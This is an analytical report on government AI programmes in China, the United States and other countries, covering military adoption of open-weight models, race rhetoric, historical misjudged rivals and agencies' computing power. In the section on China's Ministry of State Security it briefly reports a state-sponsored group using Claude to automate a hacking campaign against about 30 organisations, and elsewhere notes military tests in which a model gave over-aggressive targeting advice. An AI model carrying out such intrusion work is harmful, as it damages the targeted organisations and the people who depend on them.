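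As an example of the scale, a PLA laboratory asked in May 2025 for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which US export controls bar from sale to China, for research using a DeepSeek model with 70 billion weights and a Qwen model with 32 billion. Pre-training a 70-billion-weight model would take sixteen of these chips about 31 years, compared with about 18 days for ten thousand, so the laboratory must have planned to run or adapt existing models. The DeepSeek model was probably the one DeepSeek made by retraining Meta's Llama, so some of the PLA's "domestic" AI may be derived from an American model.

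Commercial military models may also be built on open-weight models. In 2023 the company DataExa launched Tianji, a model for planning missions, allocating forces and compiling intelligence. DataExa says the model's sources include reports from human agents. Tianji comes in versions with 7, 14, 72 and more than 130 billion weights, according to chinatechnosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*. The three smaller sizes match Qwen models, and 130 billion matches an open-weight model that Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu released in 2022. These matches suggest that DataExa adapted existing models, but it could have chosen the same sizes for its own.

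Chinese military researchers disagree about how useful DeepSeek is. A 2025 NUDT conference paper on improving military command with DeepSeek claims that the model needs about 40 per cent less energy to train than systems in GPT-4's class. That figure cannot be a direct measurement, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size or energy use. According to Cheung and Lau's summary, researchers at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy considered DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small unmanned vehicles and preferred V3 as more compact. However, DeepSeek built R1 from V3, and the two are the same size. The more careful evaluations reported that the tactical advice was unstable, including over-aggressive choices of target, and that the tests were too small to support firm conclusions. Papers like these show that the PLA is interested in DeepSeek, but they are poor evidence of how well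 it works in a military setting.

### Is there a secret Chinese superintelligence project?

There is no public evidence of a secret Chinese project to build superintelligence. People who suspect one can point to the ambitions of Chinese technology leaders and to an earlier major technical project that China kept quiet for months. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, both talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. The earlier project became public in December 2025, when Reuters revealed that a laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype of the machine that prints the most advanced chips early that year. Western governments had tried to keep such machines out of China's reach.

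Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers treat AI as a general-purpose technology for improving industry and services and do not have AGI as their goal (Chan 2026). In his account, China is competing to make models cheaper to run, get more people using them, and build AI into robots, cars and other machines. The 2017 national AI plan and the later "AI Plus" initiative both promote the use of AI in factories, hospitals and government offices. Chan does describe China's effort to build a self-sufficient chip industry as "Manhattan Project-like".

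Official plans are weak evidence against a secret project, since the government would be unlikely to announce one in them. The shortage of computing power is stronger evidence. Chan told the committee that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by several months or more, and that limited access to chips and capital held the laboratories back. Alibaba planned to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. A secret project as large as the leading companies' efforts would have to take researchers and scarce chips from Chinese laboratories, and foreign competitors would probably notice if well-known researchers stopped publishing.

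Chinese companies' practice of publishing model weights also counts against a secret project, though less strongly. A joint report by US congressional committees, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), calls open-weight distribution a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and money, to make other countries dependent on Chinese models. If the committees are right, the government is encouraging companies to release the kind of weights a secret project would keep private. But it could still let them publish good models while keeping a better one for itself.

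The main disagreement is over whether China chose its course or a lack of chips forced it. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, leaves this open in *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, writing that China puts less emphasis on large frontier models "by choice or by necessity". Chan thinks both play a part. If necessity matters more, China could change course once its factories make enough chips, and today's policy would be a poor guide to its plans a few years from now.

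A secret project at the frontier is therefore unlikely at present. A smaller one that retrained DeepSeek's published weights on secret data is quite possible, and would be as easy to hide in China as in the United States. It could produce a model unusually good at finding targets or breaking into networks, though it would not produce superintelligence.

### The Ministry of State Security

Much less is known about the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. The PLA's purchasing site does not cover the ministry, so the CSET studies contain almost nothing about what it buys.

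The most specific account is a December 2023 New York Times report that China's Ministry of State Security had asked Chinese technology companies for an AI system to track foreign diplomats, officers and spies in Beijing. The system would use cameras, vehicle number plates and phone data to produce an instant file on anyone of interest. The companies could build this surveillance software without a frontier language model.

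The ministry also pays private firms to hack for it. Documents leaked in 2024 from the contractor i-Soon, and American indictments from 2025, showed it selling stolen data and hacking services to Chinese security agencies, including the ministry. Contractors could bring commercial AI into the ministry's operations without the ministry running a model itself. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to automate much of a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations. The company did not publicly connect the group to the ministry. The hackers risked exposure by using an American company's service, which suggests that they had no tool of their own that was clearly better for the job.

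China's ordinary police belong to a separate ministry and have been more open about their use of AI. They are testing DeepSeek for analysing surveillance video and assembling case files, but mostly use it to draft documents, according to Cheung and Lau.

### Russia, France and the United Kingdom

Russia's Defence Ministry set up a department for AI in 2022, but its best-documented military AI is narrow. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets using a small onboard Nvidia computer. Russia's main language models come from the technology company Yandex and from Sberbank, a majority state-owned bank. Sberbank has published the weights of some of its GigaChat models, so the Russian armed forces could run them on their own networks, as the PLA does with DeepSeek. Sberbank is hard to classify in any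 test of state control because the government controls it but it is not a defence agency. No public evidence shows the Russian military training its own large language model.

France has gone further towards internal development. Its Defence Ministry created an AI agency, AMIAD, in 2024 to build and adapt systems for the armed forces. In 2025 the ministry opened Asgard, a classified AI supercomputer, at the Mont-Valérien fortress outside Paris. Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the French telecoms company Orange supplied it. The machine is cut off from the internet, so AMIAD can train models on secret data without sending it to a commercial cloud. In January 2026 the ministry announced a framework agreement with the French company Mistral to run its general-purpose models on infrastructure that France controls. France owns the computers and can adapt models on them, but a company still does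 the expensive pre-training.

The United Kingdom mostly buys AI from companies rather than building it inside government. Its Ministry of Defence opened a Defence AI Centre in 2022 to help the armed forces adopt AI, and in September 2025 it signed a £400 million contract with Google Cloud for a secure cloud service. It also expanded its work with Palantir, the American contractor that hosted Claude for the Pentagon. Britain's most unusual asset is the AI Security Institute, a civilian government body that tests frontier models, sometimes before their release. Through the institute, the government learns in detail what the best models can do, but the companies keep the weights.

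## How far does rivalry drive these programmes?

People who say that rivalry drives government AI may mean that officials justify their programmes by pointing to the rival, that the programmes respond to what the rival does, or that they would be smaller without the rival. American officials often mention China, so it is easy to find quotations that support the first claim. It is harder to show that a particular programme began because of something China did. The third claim can't be tested directly, because nobody can observe what the Pentagon would spend on AI if China were not a rival.

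### The reasons officials give

The Trump administration has made competition with China the centre of its AI policy. At the launch of his AI Action Plan in July 2025, Trump said that America had started the AI race and was going to win it (Axios, *AI's global race in the dark*). In September 2026 he said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States would stay ahead of China (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Later that month, a day after his government announced a channel with China for AI incidents, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

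Other officials use China as an argument against caution. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), collects several examples. Vice President J.D. Vance worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, said that military AI would be a race in which "speed wins". He considered moving too slowly riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not fully behave as people want.

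Democrats have made much the same argument. President Biden's senior officials told reporters in January 2025 that they had calculated every move on AI to keep China from getting ahead, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. But the two administrations drew nearly opposite conclusions. Biden restricted exports of advanced chips to slow China down, while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, preferred that Chinese AI systems run on American chips. Rivalry with China can justify either selling chips or withholding them, so citing it does not by itself explain an official's choice.

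Sometimes the justification came after the decision. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks said R1 proved the president right, but R1 cannot have been the reason Trump revoked the order, because Republicans had promised in their platform the previous summer to repeal it.

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an "open secret" that attaching the word China to a proposal gets it through Washington. Companies know this too. In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep pace. The New Yorker reported that one official later concluded this was a sales pitch.

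Chinese economic planners give different reasons. Transformer found that their AI Plus initiative never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and that its most urgent aims are economic growth and coping with demographic change. The five-year plan published in March 2026 includes general AI only as something to explore. Froman notes that President Xi Jinping often describes AI as "application-oriented".

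Rivals are more prominent elsewhere in Chinese policy. The 2017 national AI plan called AI a new focus of international competition. In the 2019 defence white paper, the government accused the United States of pursuing absolute military superiority and admitted that the PLA lagged far behind the world's leading armed forces. China's military planners therefore justify new technology much as the Pentagon does, by comparing themselves with the other side. Outsiders cannot tell whether the planners' internal papers emphasise this comparison more or less than the public documents do.

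### What set the programmes in motion

The main American changes of 2026 began with American companies. People who described the NSA's task force to Politico said Anthropic's Mythos triggered it, and the Pentagon brought in eight suppliers after a dispute with one company.

Mythos changed the White House's policy as well. Trump's staff had spent a year dismantling Biden's safety measures, but by the spring they were considering a formal government role in vetting new models before release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. They were alarmed by how quickly Mythos could find security flaws, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched it. Beating China was still what Axios called an "existential priority", but it had been a priority all along, so it cannot explain the timing of the change.

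Rivalry still matters in this account, since hostile states are the main reason a hacking tool interests the NSA. Its reported tests of Mythos covered rivals' networks as well as American ones. The NSA wanted the model to deal with those rivals, and Anthropic's progress led it to act in 2026.

In *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), six scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai also look mainly to American domestic causes. They interpret NSPM-11 as an attempt to redefine the government's relationship with the country's AI companies. In their account, Trump first removed Biden's rules, then steered computing power and data towards national goals through the Genesis Mission, and his officials finally intervened directly when Anthropic tried to keep its own limits on military use.

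The Fudan scholars expect other major countries to watch this closely and adjust their own policies, and they warn of pressure to catch up. They do not speak for the Chinese government, but their essay shows how a dispute over contract terms in Washington can look from abroad like a state tightening its control over a powerful technology.

Some American measures respond to Chinese actions. NSPM-11 directs security agencies to partner with companies against "malicious distillation attacks". Anthropic had already accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training models on Claude's output. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's newest models, reportedly because it feared that military or intelligence users in China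 and Russia could obtain them. These measures protect company models from a rival but don't create a government model.

China's clearest response to an American action was to push harder to make advanced chips at home after the United States restricted their export in 2022. The PLA's rush to adopt DeepSeek in 2025 looks less like a response to the United States, because it followed the success of a Chinese company's model, much as the NSA's task force followed the success of an American company's model.

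### Would the programmes be smaller without a rival?

Project Maven, which grew into the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, shows how difficult it is to separate rivalry from other motives. The deputy secretary of defence wrote in the project's founding memo, in April 2017, that the department needed AI to keep its advantage over increasingly capable adversaries and competitors. But the project's first job was to sort drone video from the campaign against Islamic State. Analysts had more footage than they could watch and would have wanted the software even if China had no AI industry.

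Current wars create the same kind of demand. The Pentagon used Claude in its operations in Iran, and both Russia and Ukraine deploy drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission, according to Arbel and Tokson. Israel is perhaps the best comparison. It is not competing to lead the world in frontier AI, but its Unit 8200 reportedly trained its own language model because it was fighting a regional conflict and had a large amount of intercepted Arabic to read.

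Budgets only roughly show how much money the argument about China brings in. The Pentagon's request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, Transformer reports. Palantir and Scale AI, two companies that sell AI to the armed forces, pushed for the increase by warning about China. In the same period, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale won one worth $249 million. But Russia also invaded Ukraine and OpenAI released ChatGPT during those years, and either event would have raised military interest in AI.

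Without China, American agencies would probably still buy frontier models to write code, summarise reports and find security holes. Companies would still build the models, since they do so mainly for profit, as CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out. But the agencies would have a weaker case for extra money and less reason to keep the models from foreigners. This is an inference from other countries and earlier programmes, and no published figure can confirm it.

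### Is there a race at all?

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, argues that there is no AI arms race. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires two comparable rivals to increase their military spending abnormally fast because of each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and arms-race growth at more than 10 per cent.

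Scharre accepts that the United States and China are arguably comparable rivals, but finds the spending far too small. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI-related research in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. This estimate must count more kinds of work than the Pentagon's own request of $800 million for the following year. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 per cent.

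The Pentagon's AI requests did grow at what Wallace would call an arms-race rate, but his test applies to total military spending, which changes little when an item that makes up 1 per cent of it doubles. The test is rather poor for AI because software can be militarily important without costing as much as a fleet, and companies pay for most of its development. Scharre still thinks the competition can do harm. He considers it a security dilemma, and in the interview he called it an "adoption competition" over which armed force can put the technology to use.

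Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, disputes the belief, held by many people in Washington, that both countries are sprinting towards AGI because the winner will gain a lasting and decisive advantage. He calls this story a "dangerous fiction". The Transformer article, written by one of his co-authors, gives much of the evidence for his view. Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise China's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would need to do. Several prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that language models will lead to AGI, and think AGI will require a body that can act in the physical world.

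According to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the existing race to AGI is mostly between American companies. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) likewise think that states are not racing to AGI, although they accept that some people believe such a race has begun.

The critics often point out that people who promote the race story profit from it. That is a good reason to check the story, but it does not make the story false. Transformer discloses a connection of its own: its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded two research centres that shaped Biden's China policy. A more serious weakness in the critics' case is that they rely heavily on published Chinese plans and visible investment, which might not reveal a secret project.

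Arbel and Tokson object to the idea of an AI race because development has no finish line and a lead does not last. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept its methods quiet. DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Rivals had learned from o1 that the approach worked, so they knew where to put their effort.

Much then depends on whether AI can speed up its own improvement. If it can, a lead of a few months might grow until nobody could catch up, and the race would in effect have a winner. Arbel and Tokson doubt that a lead would grow this way, because returns usually diminish and because chips and electricity would still limit the leader. The people who most fear losing a race to China generally expect that it would.

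Even a false belief that a race is under way can set off a security dilemma and so start a real race. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they urge the United States not to provoke it.

There is little direct evidence of this so far. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its Action Plan. A Chinese participant there said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The remark suggests that the American language weakened their position, but it does not show that Beijing changed its policy.

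### Three rivals that the United States misjudged

The United States has several times built up a technology partly out of fear of a rival that turned out to be much weaker than it seemed. Fear of a German atomic bomb started the Manhattan Project. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. He had no access to intelligence on the German work and assumed that German scientists knew what he knew. The warning also supported his request to speed up his own project.

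According to the Nuclear Museum, American planners assumed, unless they had firm knowledge to the contrary, that Germany's best scientists had the full capacity of German industry behind them. This was hard to test because secrecy meant military intelligence officers could not be told about atomic energy, so they did not know what to look for. But the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* recounts that by the end of 1942 the Germans had decided a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, and that they never moved from research to large-scale industrial work.

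British intelligence had largely worked out by the end of 1943 that Germany was not close to an atomic bomb, but General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, would not accept the conclusion as final while any real doubt remained. He had set up the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the Allied armies into Europe to seize laboratories, documents and researchers. In November 1944, eight months before the first American test, the team found papers in Strasbourg that convinced its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in reactor research. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes his later account.

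The discovery did not slow the American project. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos because the project's original purpose had gone. The United States went on to use the bomb against Japan, which was nowhere near having one. Girlando (2026), in *The Bomb, the Hubris, and the Spectre*, repeats a story that Groves said around March 1944 that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. The story rests mainly on Rotblat's recollection, published four decades later, so it is weak evidence of what Groves intended.

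American intelligence then made the opposite mistake. According to Houghton's doctoral thesis, American analysts expected a Soviet bomb in 1953 at the earliest, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949.

Fear of a missile gap began in 1957, when the Soviet Union took a real lead by testing the first intercontinental missile and launching the first satellite, Sputnik. American intelligence soon estimated that the Soviets could have as many as 500 missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In fact, the United States was well ahead by then. American satellites photographed the Soviet Union and found very few missiles. By September 1961 the official estimate was 10 to 25 launchers, and the true number was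 probably even lower.

President Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap. Kennedy still asked Congress for more missiles the next month, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. McNamara admitted in a 1967 speech that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. He had planned for what the Soviet Union might be able to build. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in intercontinental missiles, probably in part because of the American build-up.

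The case closest to AI is the Strategic Computing Initiative, which DARPA launched in 1983. A year earlier Japan's trade ministry had begun its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge. Japanese companies were taking the market for memory chips from American ones, and many Americans feared that AI would be next. DARPA planned to spend about $600 million over five years on machine intelligence, including a self-driving military vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. Its computing managers had wanted a bigger programme anyway, and the Japanese project helped them get the money from Congress.

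The Fifth Generation project missed its main goals. Cheaper general-purpose computers overtook its specialised machines, and by the early 1990s it was clear that Japan had not taken the lead in AI. Disappointing results at home did more to end the American programme than developments in Japan did. Its vehicle could follow a road but handled shadows poorly, and from 1987 DARPA cut much of its AI funding and moved towards high-performance computing.

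Researchers on the Japanese project published their work and welcomed foreign visitors, so Americans could have judged its progress far more easily than Groves could judge Germany's. They overestimated it largely because they took the project's published goals as a forecast. Some Americans may have made a similar mistake when they read China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 as proof of a race to AGI.

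## Do agencies have more computing power than companies?

Agencies almost certainly do not have more computing power than companies. In 2026 American intelligence agencies were short of the chips they needed just to run the newest commercial models on secret networks, while companies were building the largest AI data centres in the world. The government could narrow the gap by using its legal powers over land, electricity, exports and the order in which suppliers serve their customers.

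### The shortage on classified networks

In May 2026, unnamed current and former officials told The New York Times that the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to get advanced chips for the spy agencies. The administration was also redirecting $800 million from other purposes to get computing capacity sooner, according to *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, The Philadelphia Inquirer's reprint of the report. A White House spokesman would not discuss the shortage and complained of "selectively sourced, unverified claims", without saying which claims were wrong.

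The agencies lacked Nvidia's Grace Blackwell, which combines a general-purpose processor with AI chips. In its best-known form, 72 AI chips share a single rack and work almost as one large chip. The rack draws about 120 kilowatts, many times more than an ordinary server rack, and needs liquid cooling. The officials said that the newest versions of ChatGPT require this hardware, so the CIA and the NSA could not test or use them on their classified networks. The models probably need it for its memory, since Nvidia's previous servers joined only eight chips and could not hold as large a model.

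Anthropic's Mythos runs more efficiently on the new chips but also works on the older ones. To get around the shortage, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, let the NSA keep using Mythos even though the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The NSA would have needed more than new chips to use ChatGPT, because OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon did not cover the agency.

The agencies run most of their classified models on Amazon Web Services' secret cloud, and in earlier years they did not budget enough for buildings that could house the latest chips. A company cannot quickly hand over a commercial data centre instead, because a classified site must be cut off from other networks and have accredited rooms, cleared staff and approved encryption for any data that leaves. A commercial site usually holds many customers' machines and has public internet connections throughout.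 Older classified sites have already passed inspection, but many were designed for air-cooled racks that use a fraction of the power the latest chips need. Converting either kind of building takes months, and putting up a new one is often easier.

Amazon announced in November 2025 that it would spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of new computing capacity for the US government, with construction to begin in 2026. It did not say how much of the capacity would be classified. In June 2026 it opened a secret-level cloud for defence contractors and offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits (Konkel, 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*). The credits reduce an agency's bill, but the agency can spend them only on machines that Amazon has already installed.

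Amazon will also have competition. In July the cloud company CoreWeave and the contractor Leidos said they would run CoreWeave's AI cloud inside data centres accredited for the most sensitive intelligence (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*). CoreWeave specialises in renting out Nvidia chips, so the partnership could bring new hardware to the agencies faster than a general cloud provider would. The announcement does not establish how many chips the classified cloud will have, or when.

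### What Congress did with the request

The administration could move the $800 million between existing accounts, but it needed Congress to provide the $9 billion. At the start of December 2026, there was still no public record that Congress had done so.

The money may have been part of the $67.1 billion in extra defence funding that the White House requested on 24 June, mostly for the war with Iran. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Supplemental Budget Request* (2026) lists $12.1 billion of that under "Other Classified Programs". That amount is large enough to include the money for the chips, but nothing public confirms that it does. A week later, members of the House defence spending subcommittee reportedly asked for more details at a closed hearing.

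House Republicans then tried budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass spending by a simple majority. Roll Call's *GOP budget blueprint targets Iran war, farm aid and elections* (2026) reports that their plan gave the House Intelligence Committee a target of $13 billion, close to the classified line in the White House request. The House adopted the plan 216 to 214 on 22 July, according to ETV Bharat's *House Republicans Adopt $95 Billion Package For The Iran War* (2026), but the plan only instructed committees to draft a bill. The Senate was reluctant from the start, and reconciliation "appears to hit dead end", according to a later headline on the page of Defense Daily's *AI-Focused Defense Firms Increase Lobbying Expenditures by More Than 60 Percent*.

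Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Starting in January, Republicans will therefore be unable to fund the chips with only their own votes, though the new majority could still pay for them in an ordinary spending bill.

The House Intelligence Committee (2026) has separately approved a bill "significantly increasing funding" for the use of frontier models in intelligence and cyber work. Its public summary gives no amount. The bill sets policy and authorises spending levels, but Congress must still appropriate the money separately.

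It would be hard to find $9 billion in the main intelligence budget without cutting something else. Congress gave the National Intelligence Program $78.1 billion for fiscal 2026, and the agencies asked for $82 billion for 2027, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*. The chip request is more than twice that increase. The separate Military Intelligence Program has more room. The agencies requested $50 billion for it, up from the $31 billion provided in 2026.

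### How much computing would $9 billion buy?

Agencies don't have much computing power by the standards of the technology companies. In April 2026 Chan put the year's planned investment by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion. After the companies published their first-quarter results, the total was about $725 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. The $9 billion requested for the agencies is about 1.2 per cent of that. The comparison is rough, because the agencies might spend the $9 billion over several years, while the $725 billion is one year's spending on everything from land to chips.

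Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion. At that price, $9 billion would buy 150 to 180 megawatts. Amazon's plan for the US government implies a lower price of about $38 billion per gigawatt, at which the same money would buy roughly 230 megawatts. A Blackwell chip needs around two kilowatts, including its share of the power for other processors, networking and cooling, so the request would pay for something like 75,000 to 115,000 chips. The $800 million would add 13 to 21 megawatts.

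In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the research group Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. The whole $9 billion would therefore buy between a sixth and a quarter of one company's biggest site. It might buy less, since secure buildings cost more than commercial ones, but it could buy more if Amazon paid for the buildings and the agencies paid only for chips.

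This would still be a lot of computing power for one project. If each Blackwell chip did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 75,000 of them could train the 70-billion-weight model in the earlier example, which takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, in just under a day. But the officials described the chips as a way to test and use companies' models. Several agencies would share them, and analysts' questions would take up much of the chips' time, so the request isn't evidence of a plan to train a frontier model.

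### Public and private supercomputers

Governments used to own most of the world's large AI computers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 machines that operated between 2019 and early 2025. Over that period, companies' share of the total computing performance rose from about 40 to 80 per cent, while the share of governments and universities fell from roughly 60 to less than 20 per cent. Public bodies kept buying new machines, but companies bought far more once they saw that larger models could make money.

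The study covers only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing performance, because many owners don't disclose their machines. Any secret government computer would be missing from it, but so would many company computers, and a hidden government machine would have to be enormous to reverse a gap of this size.

The Energy Department owns the American government's largest publicly known supercomputers. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has 44,544 AMD chips and simulates nuclear weapons, which the United States no longer tests. Pilz and colleagues calculated that it had 22 per cent of the AI performance of xAI's first Colossus, the leading machine in March 2025. The department's two other large machines, Frontier in Tennessee and Aurora in Illinois, have about 38,000 and 64,000 AI chips. Together, the three have fewer chips than Colossus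 had in March 2025.

| Machine or purchase | AI chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, Energy Department | 44,544 | About 30 MW |
| Colossus, xAI, in March 2025 | 200,000 | About 300 MW |
| The $9 billion request (estimate) | 75,000 to 115,000 | 150 to 230 MW |
| Colossus 2, xAI, in September 2026 | No confirmed count | About 946 MW |

The chips in the table are of different generations, so electrical power is a better guide to scale than chip count, although a megawatt of Blackwell chips performs more computation than a megawatt of older ones. Weapons designers, climate scientists and physicists also compete for time on the Energy Department's computers, and the department chose the hardware partly for high-precision simulation, which language models do not need.

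In October 2025 the department announced Solstice, a much larger machine with 100,000 Blackwell chips that it plans to build with Nvidia and Oracle at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. In a similar deal with the chipmaker AMD for machines in Tennessee, companies are to supply equipment and capital in exchange for a share of the computing power. Such deals get the government modern chips without a large appropriation, but it has to share the machines with the companies.

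The House Intelligence Committee's bill would deny intelligence funding to any national laboratory that admits people from countries such as China, Russia and Iran. Laboratories that do open science would have to choose between that funding and some of their foreign researchers.

### Powers that only a government has

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets US government agencies attach a priority rating to an order. If the supplier cannot deliver both rated and ordinary orders on time, it must deliver the rated ones first. A higher rating, for the most urgent programmes, takes precedence over the standard one. The Pentagon rates about 300,000 orders a year, mostly for routine items such as aircraft parts, so officials and manufacturers know how the system works.

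A rated order under the Defense Production Act could get Grace Blackwell racks to an intelligence agency months earlier by delaying deliveries to a company such as Microsoft or Meta. The agency could also rate its orders for transformers and cooling equipment. It would still have to pay the normal price, so the act would do little for an agency waiting for Congress to approve its money. The act also applies mainly within the United States. Nvidia has to obey a rated order, but TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, produces most of them in Taiwan.

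The act also allows the president to allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. In principle, the president could order a cloud company to reserve part of an existing data centre for the government. Presidents have rarely used this power since the early Cold War, no court has ruled on its use for AI computing, and a company that lost a large part of its capacity would probably sue. According to press reports, Hegseth threatened in February 2026 to use the act against Anthropic, but he wanted different terms of use for Claude, not more chips.

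Seizing a data centre outright would be harder. President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills in April 1952, when a strike threatened supplies for the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later, because Congress had not given him the power. The original Defense Production Act allowed the president to requisition some property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A president who wanted to take over a company's computers today would need new legislation or a very broad reading of existing laws.

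The government can offer land more easily. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for private AI data centres and power plants. Some of this land already has guards, fences and strong connections to the electricity grid because the department or its predecessors used it for nuclear work. That same month, President Trump ordered agencies to speed up federal permits for large data centres. The energy secretary can also order power plants to keep running in an emergency, and has used that authority to delay the closure of coal plants.

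Even with federal permits, a project can wait years for large gas turbines, and states and local utilities control many of the decisions about new power lines. Companies have sometimes got round these delays without federal help. xAI says it built the first 100,000-chip stage of Colossus in 122 days, in a disused factory in Memphis, and it ran the site partly on portable gas turbines. So far the federal government has mostly used its powers over land and permits to help companies build faster, which does not reduce their lead over the agencies.

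Washington's most distinctive power is over exports. The Commerce Department can stop Nvidia from selling advanced chips to a foreign buyer, which limits a rival's computing power and may leave more chips for Americans. In 2025 some members of Congress wanted to require chipmakers to offer their products to American customers before selling them to China, but Congress left the proposal out of that year's defence bill. In December 2025 Trump loosened the controls. He agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue, but not chips from the next generation, Blackwell.

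Enforcement of the chip controls has been a weakness. In October 2026 The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a Chinese intelligence asset had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer. Megaspeed already faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China, according to Lau and colleagues. The Commerce Department responded in November with an interim final rule meant to close a loophole in the controls (Dille 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*). By then, members of both parties were pressing for stricter controls in the year-end defence bill.

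### Chinese chips and state computing centres

China's government has more direct control over the country's computing power, but there is less of it. In Pilz and colleagues' data, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing performance in March 2025 and China had about 15 per cent. China's share may be an underestimate, because Chinese owners have become more secretive about their machines.

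Chinese chips made up 41 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025, and Huawei sold about half of those, according to Chan. Before 2023, Nvidia alone had at least 90 per cent of that market. Chan reports that Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest chip, the Ascend 950PR, in 2026, and that its competitor Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000 AI chips.

According to the manufacturers' specifications, an Ascend 950PR performs about a fifth as many operations per second as a Blackwell chip at the same precision. Huawei's planned output for the year would therefore provide as much computing power as about 150,000 to 170,000 Blackwell chips. On the estimate above, the American spy agencies' single request would buy about 44 to 77 per cent as much computing power as Huawei's planned output.

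Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, it outperforms Nvidia's 72-chip rack by about 70 per cent but uses nearly four times as much electricity. China can supply the extra electricity more easily than the United States could, because it has been adding power plants much faster.

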